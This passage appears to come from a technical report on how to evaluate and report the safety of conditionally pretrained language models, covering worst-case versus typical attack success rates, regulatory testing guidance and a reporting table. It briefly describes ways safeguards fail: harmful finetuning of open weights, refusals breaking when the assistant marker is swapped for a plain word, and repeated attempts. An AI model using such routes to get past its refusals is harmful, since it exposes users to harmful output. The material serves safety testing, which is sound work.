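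Worst-case scores can also be uninformative. Anyone with the weights can finetune a model on harmful answers, and most open models would then score badly. Ranking them by that score would be little help in judging which is safer for ordinary users.

Developers choose the deployment condition, so they can choose one that makes the model look good. Conditions also change after release, through a leaked token or a wrongly configured tokenizer. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, replacing the special assistant marker with the ordinary word "assistant" in the chat format made refusals break down in all the models. Someone running open weights in unfamiliar software could make that change by accident.

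Adversaries can also try again. If each answer independently had an 8% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in five attempts would be

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%

Answers to the same prompt are usually similar, so the real attack success rate (ASR) over five attempts would lie between 8% and 34%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses this stricter count, the worst of five attempts per request, for most of its attacks. A table should never put single-attempt and worst-of-five ASRs in the same column.

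The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, supports worst-case testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary by a non-profit that works on AI risk, signatories must give qualified outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. For a conditional model, that would plausibly include versions without the positive token. The International Network's guidance mentions averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, so it supports both kinds of score.

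This guidance applies to conditional pretraining only by analogy. The Network's document doesn't cover testing safeguards or how a model tends to behave, and ASR measures both. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which almost certainly excludes every small research model in this literature.

The two positions are easier to reconcile once the tester specifies who will have access to the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that the Code requires tests to match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the expected context of use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has developers state what their safeguards must achieve as the first of five steps in evaluating them. A developer who claims that the token protects users of a hosted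 service has to test that service against hostile prompts. Those users can't reach the 70% as long as the server controls the token. Anyone who downloads the weights can, so leaving the figure out of a report on downloadable weights would be misleading.

Evaluators also need to compare the worst case with the standard model under the same access. If an adversary can finetune the standard model to an ASR of 75% in an afternoon, the negative token saves the adversary some work but doesn't make a worse outcome possible. If the adversary can never get the standard model above 45%, conditional pretraining has added a real risk, and the gain of 32 points doesn't offset it for an open release.

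Developers should choose and record the headline condition before they see any results. With six filled cells, two or three decoders and tests before and after finetuning, some combination will nearly always look good.

### What to report

| Release | Headline score | Scores to print beside it | Details to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | ASR with hostile user prompts, through the full service with its token and decoder | ASR on ordinary harmful requests; ASR without the token; the standard model with a safety prefix; over-refusal in the deployed setup | Who can change the token; how the tokenizer treats its name; attempts per prompt |
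| Open weights | The highest ASR with no token, the positive token or the negative token | ASR in the recommended setup; ASR after benign and harmful finetuning; the standard model under the same attacks | Token names; chat format; decoder; whether the model can write the tokens |
| Base model for further training | ASR without a token after benign finetuning | All six cells of the crossed design before and after finetuning; capability in the same conditions | Finetuning data, including any safety examples; label audit; number of training runs |
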